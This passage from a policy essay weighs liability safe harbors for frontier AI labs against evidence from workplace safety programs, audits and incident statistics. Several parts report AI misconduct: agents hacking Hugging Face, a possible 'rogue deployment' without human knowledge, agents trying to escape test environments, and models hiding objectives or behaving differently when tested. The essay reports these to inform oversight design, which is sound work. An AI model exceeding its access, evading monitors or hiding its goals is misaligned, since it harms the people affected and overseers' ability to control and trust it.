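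A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group. But their high scores don't show that joining made a difference, just as VPP members' low injury rates don't. The White House set up no way to monitor the companies.

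Twelve companies have also published safety frameworks, which describe how they will identify and control catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. Many companies wrote only that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, and seven gave internal auditors no role.

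Even a high score wouldn't show that a company follows its framework. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI had promised to share evaluation results but released its model Grok 4 without a model card. The scoring also isn't fully independent, because the researchers' organization, SaferAI, helped write the framework that came third.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers a wider range of evidence, including model tests and whistleblower policies. The institute campaigns for stricter AI laws, but a panel of seven outside experts assigned the grades. Anthropic got the highest grade of the nine companies, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous.

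Anthropic's change to its safety policy is the best documented. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy set capability levels and the protections each one required, and the company promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to achieve the strictest protections alone. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive also said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

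Anthropic says the old policy did some good. To meet its own standard, the company built filters that block dangerous requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons, and it has kept them. If the policy caused this, it improved the company's controls without any legal relief, but the only evidence is the company's own account.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report another of the company's reasons, which matters for any safe harbor. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive protections or a pause. The new policy relies on public risk reports every three to six months. Williams and Freund welcome these reports but point out that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. It must submit a report to outside review only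 if the model is extremely capable and the public version is heavily redacted.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI agents worked together over several days in July 2026 to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### What auditors can verify

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of audit. Its many co-authors include both Ball and Weil, who disagree about whether to shield developers from lawsuits, though co-authors did not have to endorse every claim.

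| Level | Time and access | What it can find | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; use of the model and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Months; test logs, decision records and staff interviews | Negligence and cherry-picked results in the areas sampled | Problems in other areas; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
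| 3 | Years; full access to models, records and staff | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous; hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only the first level was achievable. They expected the second to be achievable by mid-2026 and thought the other two might be possible in 2027 if heavy investment began soon.

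Auditors at the first two levels mostly assume that the company isn't trying to deceive them. That may be reasonable when a company hires an auditor to find its own weaknesses, but much less so when passing would protect the company from a billion-dollar lawsuit. A safe harbor therefore needs a higher level of audit than a voluntary program does.

An auditor can also assess one system correctly but draw the wrong conclusion about the company. A lab may have a well-protected public model and a riskier one that only its staff use. Changing a filter or giving a model a new tool can make an earlier test result irrelevant.

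Some claims are hard to verify even when the company is honest. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that tests of a model's behavior can show that it has a dangerous ability, but not that it has no hidden objective. A model that hides such an objective whenever it is tested will produce the same results as a model without one.

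Reading a model's internal activity may help detect deception. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which simple detectors that did this caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But if only one response in 1,000 is deceptive, then out of a million responses, a detector that catches 95% will flag 950 deceptive ones and about 10,000 honest ones. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outside auditors rarely get. Seth and Sankarapu don't think such methods are mature enough to settle the question alone.

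METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has had more access than most. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models, and confidential information about how they used and monitored them, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made it very hard to shut down.

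METR disclosed the limits of this arrangement. Companies could withdraw without public notice until they approved the use of their confidential information, so readers couldn't know whether a company had left because it disliked the findings. METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions, and said that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced the process. It stands by its conclusions. But these companies weren't seeking any legal benefit, and an auditor would face more pressure if a client's liability shield depended on its report.

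METR also wants better access for investigators after an incident. According to The Decoder, it thinks they need to be able to rerun the models, read complete transcripts and interview staff. The three outside investigators of the July hack worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

### How labs differ from factories

| | Workplaces and plants in the main studies | Frontier AI labs |
|---|---|---|
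| Measure of harm | Injuries, or releases of listed chemicals | No agreed measure |
| Number of peers | Hundreds or thousands | Nine in the *AI Safety Index* |
| Outside inspection | Infrequent, but inspectors can enter and impose fines | Mostly voluntary; Illinois will require audits from 2028 |
| Speed of change | The effect of one inspection lasted up to five years | Models change almost weekly |
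| Worst case | An explosion or a large toxic release | Harm across many countries, possibly far beyond what the company could pay for |

Attempts to rank AI labs already lack an agreed measure. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20% for their written frameworks, while the rating project AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20% for their safety practices more broadly. The ratings disagree because they measure different things, and neither measures harm. A regulator would also have to decide how to compare the harm from a stolen model, a fraud planned with a chatbot and an agent that breaks into another company's computers.

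Labs also change faster than researchers can study them. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of whether its models could help people do dangerous biological work. The results were ambiguous, and Anthropic says such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also lists five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Ball notes that developers update their models almost weekly, so a certificate based on an annual audit could be about fifty updates out of date by the end of the year.

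Because of these differences, the effect sizes in earlier studies don't apply to AI labs. Certification reduced injuries by 20% at American workplaces, but we can't use that figure to predict how much a lab's program would reduce cyberattacks. Estimates of what firms lose when inspections stop are also of little use, because labs have few inspections now. The proposals for AI developers mostly relax liability, and there is much less evidence about the effects of doing that.

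Selection should be a problem with AI labs too, since those that already have good controls will find it easiest to qualify. The evidence about weak checks probably also applies, because it depends on incentives that labs share with other firms. The finding that facilities with poor records didn't clearly improve is less certain to apply, but it is a reason not to expect a voluntary program to fix the worst labs.

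### Too few labs to count serious incidents

Suppose five labs are inside a safe harbor and five are outside, and each lab has a 10% chance of a serious incident every year. Over five years, each group has 25 lab-years and can expect 2.5 incidents. If the safe harbor halves its members' risk, they can expect 1.25.

Even if the safe harbor halved its members' risk, the difference in incidents would be too small to detect. Members would have fewer incidents than the other labs only about two times in three, more about one time in six, and the same number otherwise. If the safe harbor had no effect, members would still have fewer incidents 40% of the time.

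At the usual 5% threshold, the difference between the groups would be significant only if it were about as large as zero versus six or one versus seven. If the risk were halved, the chance of a result that extreme would be about 1%. An 80% chance of detecting the effect would require roughly 430 lab-years in each group, which would take 86 years with five labs in each group.

An increase in harm would also be hard to detect. If relief made members careless and doubled their risk to 20% a year, the same kind of study would take about 39 years to detect the increase, so supporters could truthfully say for decades that there was no statistically significant evidence of harm.

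These calculations are optimistic because they assume that the labs in the two groups were equally safe to begin with and that incidents are independent. In practice, a disaster at one lab would probably change how all ten behaved.

### Near misses, audit findings and security tests

Near misses happen more often than actual failures, so they would give researchers more to count. A near miss might be an AI agent that tries to leave its test environment before a monitor stops it, or an employee who almost sends model weights to the wrong person. Brundage and colleagues write that in aviation, near misses are often early warnings of later failures.

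If each lab recorded 20 near misses a year, five labs would record 500 in five years. Five labs with half that rate would record 250, and chance alone would be unlikely to explain the difference. But with only five labs in each group, one badly run lab could account for much of it. Researchers would do better to measure each lab for at least a year before the safe harbor began and then compare how much the rate changed in each group.

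A lab can lower its count of near misses by defining them narrowly, keeping fewer logs or discouraging staff from reporting them. Better monitoring will raise the count, as in the earlier example of cloud providers. A regulator should therefore reward labs for reporting near misses, and never grant relief for having few of them. The regulator could also plant harmless test events and see how many the lab catches. It should adjust the count for how much the lab uses its agents, since a lab that doubles its agents will probably have more near misses even if each agent is as safe as before.

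Audit findings depend on how hard the auditor looks. A lab could steer the auditor toward its best-run product, fix only what the last audit covered, or pressure the auditor to call a serious failure minor. Auditors could make their findings more comparable by choosing systems at random from a complete list and using the same procedures at every lab. A second team could then repeat part of the work, as in the Gujarat trial.

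The results of security tests are harder to dispute. An outside team could try to steal a dummy file that the lab protects the same way as its model weights, or to get forbidden answers from a model through ordinary customer accounts. The measure would be the share of attempts that succeed. A lab could still prepare for the attacks it expects or give the testers' accounts special treatment, and some models can distinguish tests from real use. Testers can reduce these problems by working unannounced and changing their methods every year. They would have to use each new method at every lab at about the same time, because otherwise a rise in successful attacks might only reflect harder tests.

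None of these measures can show how well a program prevents a catastrophe. A lab could improve on all three while its risk of a catastrophe stayed the same, just as a chemical plant can reduce ordinary injuries without reducing its risk of an explosion.

### The developer plans against the evidence

Illinois SB 3444 would have given relief to developers that published a safety protocol and followed it until release. Nobody would have checked their compliance until after a disaster. Evidence from California's written safety programs and EPA's selection of Performance Track members makes a fairly strong case against relying on paperwork. xAI's missing model card suggests that labs' documents can be unreliable too.

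Developers would choose their own private regulator under Ball's plan, and they will choose their own auditor under the Illinois law that passed. That arrangement failed in Gujarat but apparently not at the workplaces certified under OHSAS 18001, which had their own reasons to prevent injuries. A lab suffers only part of the harm when one of its customers carries out a cyberattack, so it is more like the polluting plants in Gujarat than the certified workplaces.

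Ball expects competition among private regulators to discourage needless rules, but none of the studies discussed earlier tested competition among certifiers. With so few labs, competition could make certifiers less independent. Brundage and colleagues note that other industries often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if it supplies more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. A certifier whose clients all paid equal fees would need at least seven to stay below 15%. If the nine companies in the *AI Safety Index* were the only clients, two competing certifiers couldn't both stay below 15% unless they had other income. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients.

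Both plans would also grant relief before a developer had shown results. Ball's shield would take effect as soon as a developer was certified, and SB 3444's protection would have begun when a model was released. A waiting period like OSHA's one-year rule for Star applicants would give auditors a record to examine as well as a plan, though it wouldn't remove selection effects.

### A design that fits the evidence

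Legislators have little reason to offer labs legal relief in exchange for controls they can require, as Illinois has done with audits. They might still offer it if they couldn't pass a mandate or wanted labs to take precautions that are hard to specify in advance. In that case, the evidence favors a safe harbor with the following terms.

Auditors would check what the lab does by picking a recent release and tracing who approved it, what test results that person had seen, and whether the lab had followed its own rules. They would also try to break the lab's safeguards and interview staff without managers present. Auditors would decide whether a model had reached a danger threshold, because the lab would have an incentive to delay declaring it.

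A public body should assign the auditors, set their fees, and pay them from a common fund financed by a levy on every lab in the program. If a level-two audit cost $1 million, it would take 0.2% of revenue from a lab that earned $500 million a year. Finding enough auditors would be harder than paying them. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating frontier AI safety at dedicated organizations, and many AI experts own shares in the labs. The public body could choose a lead auditor at random from those without such shares and let that auditor hire specialists who own shares, provided they disclose them.

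Government inspectors should still be able to visit AI labs without notice, and passing an audit shouldn't protect a lab from enforcement. Short and Toffel found that firms were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves when regulators watched them closely.

A lab's legal relief should grow with its record. It might get no relief in its first year, then a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care after good results, and later protection from punitive damages. The record should consist mainly of audits and security tests, because a few years without a disaster is weak evidence of safety. A lab with a 20% chance of a serious incident each year still has a 51% chance of going three years without one, compared with 86% for a lab with a 5% chance each year.

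**Regulators should remove relief quickly.** A lab would lose its relief for future harm if it refused access, hid an incident or made a major change without review. OSHA could let a workplace with above-average injuries stay in VPP for up to six years, which is too long for a lab that changes its models every week. The US government can act faster. The Future of Life Institute notes that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 only days after the model's release. But a lab that promptly reports its own failure shouldn't lose its relief just for reporting it, or labs will have a reason to stop looking for failures.

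The safe harbor should limit what a lab pays in damages only if insurance or a fund covers the victims' losses. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) describes a partial precedent in nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for radiation damage at the most insurance the industry can get, so that victims get paid quickly. But the damage can exceed the cap. If ten labs each put $100 million into a fund, it could pay for a $1 billion disaster but only a tenth of a $10 billion one. Labs should remain liable for the losses the fund can't cover.

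A safe harbor for AI labs should start in stages. Every lab that applied would go through at least a year of audits and tests before any of them got relief from lawsuits. The regulator would then admit qualified labs in random order and compare the admitted labs with those still waiting. It could also randomize within labs, for example by randomly choosing which of several hundred internal systems get an extra surprise test and checking later whether those systems became more secure. This would provide enough cases to measure the effect of the tests, but not the effect of relief from lawsuits, because that relief applies to the whole company.

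The support for these terms is uneven.

| Feature | What the evidence shows | What rests on analogy or argument |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on practice | Injuries fell in several programs that checked practice, though not in every data set | Auditors can judge a lab's practices as well as a factory's |
| Independent auditors | A randomized trial in Gujarat found more honest reports and less pollution | The reform would work where results are harder to measure than smoke |
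| Continued inspections | Inspections reduced injuries by about 9% at dangerous workplaces | Inspections would also make labs safer |
| Growing relief | No direct test | The incentive to keep improving |
| Fast removal | VPP and Performance Track kept members with serious problems | Faster removal would reduce harm |
| Compensation | No evidence that it reduces harm | Fairness to victims, and the example of nuclear power |
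| Phased start | Randomization removes selection on average | Ten labs are enough to learn something useful |

### Objections to the analogy

Kierans and colleagues describe a disagreement over how much AI policy can borrow from other dangerous industries. Some writers think existing safety systems need only small changes. Others have found that methods from aviation and medical devices reveal hazards in AI systems, but stay workable only with continuous monitoring after release. A third group would choose a different tool for each kind of harm. This third view best fits the evidence on safe harbors, because in the chemical industry the same kind of program seemed to work better against accidents than against pollution.

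One serious objection is that an AI model might behave differently when it is being tested. A factory can't do this, although its managers can. Repeat measurements exposed false reports in Gujarat, but repeating a test on a model that hides its objectives will only produce the same false result. Independent auditors would make labs' reports more honest, but they wouldn't solve this problem, so a certificate shouldn't protect a lab from legal claims over a model's hidden behavior.

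A program's average results may also be a poor guide to whether it prevents catastrophes. Suppose that each year a lab's models cause $100 million of minor harm and have a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, so the expected harm is $1.1 billion a year. A program that prevented 90% of the minor harm and none of the disasters would look very successful, but it would reduce expected harm by only 8%. For nuclear power, which is a closer comparison, Kierans and colleagues cite research that found formal compliance had allowed Japanese operators and officials to overlook serious safety problems before the 2011 Fukushima disaster.

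Supporters of a shield could object that labs are easier to supervise than factories. Ball points out that the government could watch the few frontier companies without a huge increase in staff. Level-two audits of all nine companies in the *AI Safety Index* would cost roughly $9 million a year. This is a good reason to expect better supervision than OSHA can give millions of workplaces. But a regulator that can check every lab doesn't need to save time by skipping the safer ones, which removes one of the main arguments for relief.

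AI labs also differ from factories in how competition affects safety. If one factory stops production to repair a dangerous machine, its competitors' machines don't become more dangerous. But Anthropic fears that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead. A voluntary safe harbor wouldn't solve that problem, because its conditions would slow the labs that joined and leave the others free to continue. If Anthropic is right, the most burdensome precautions will have to be compulsory for every frontier developer.
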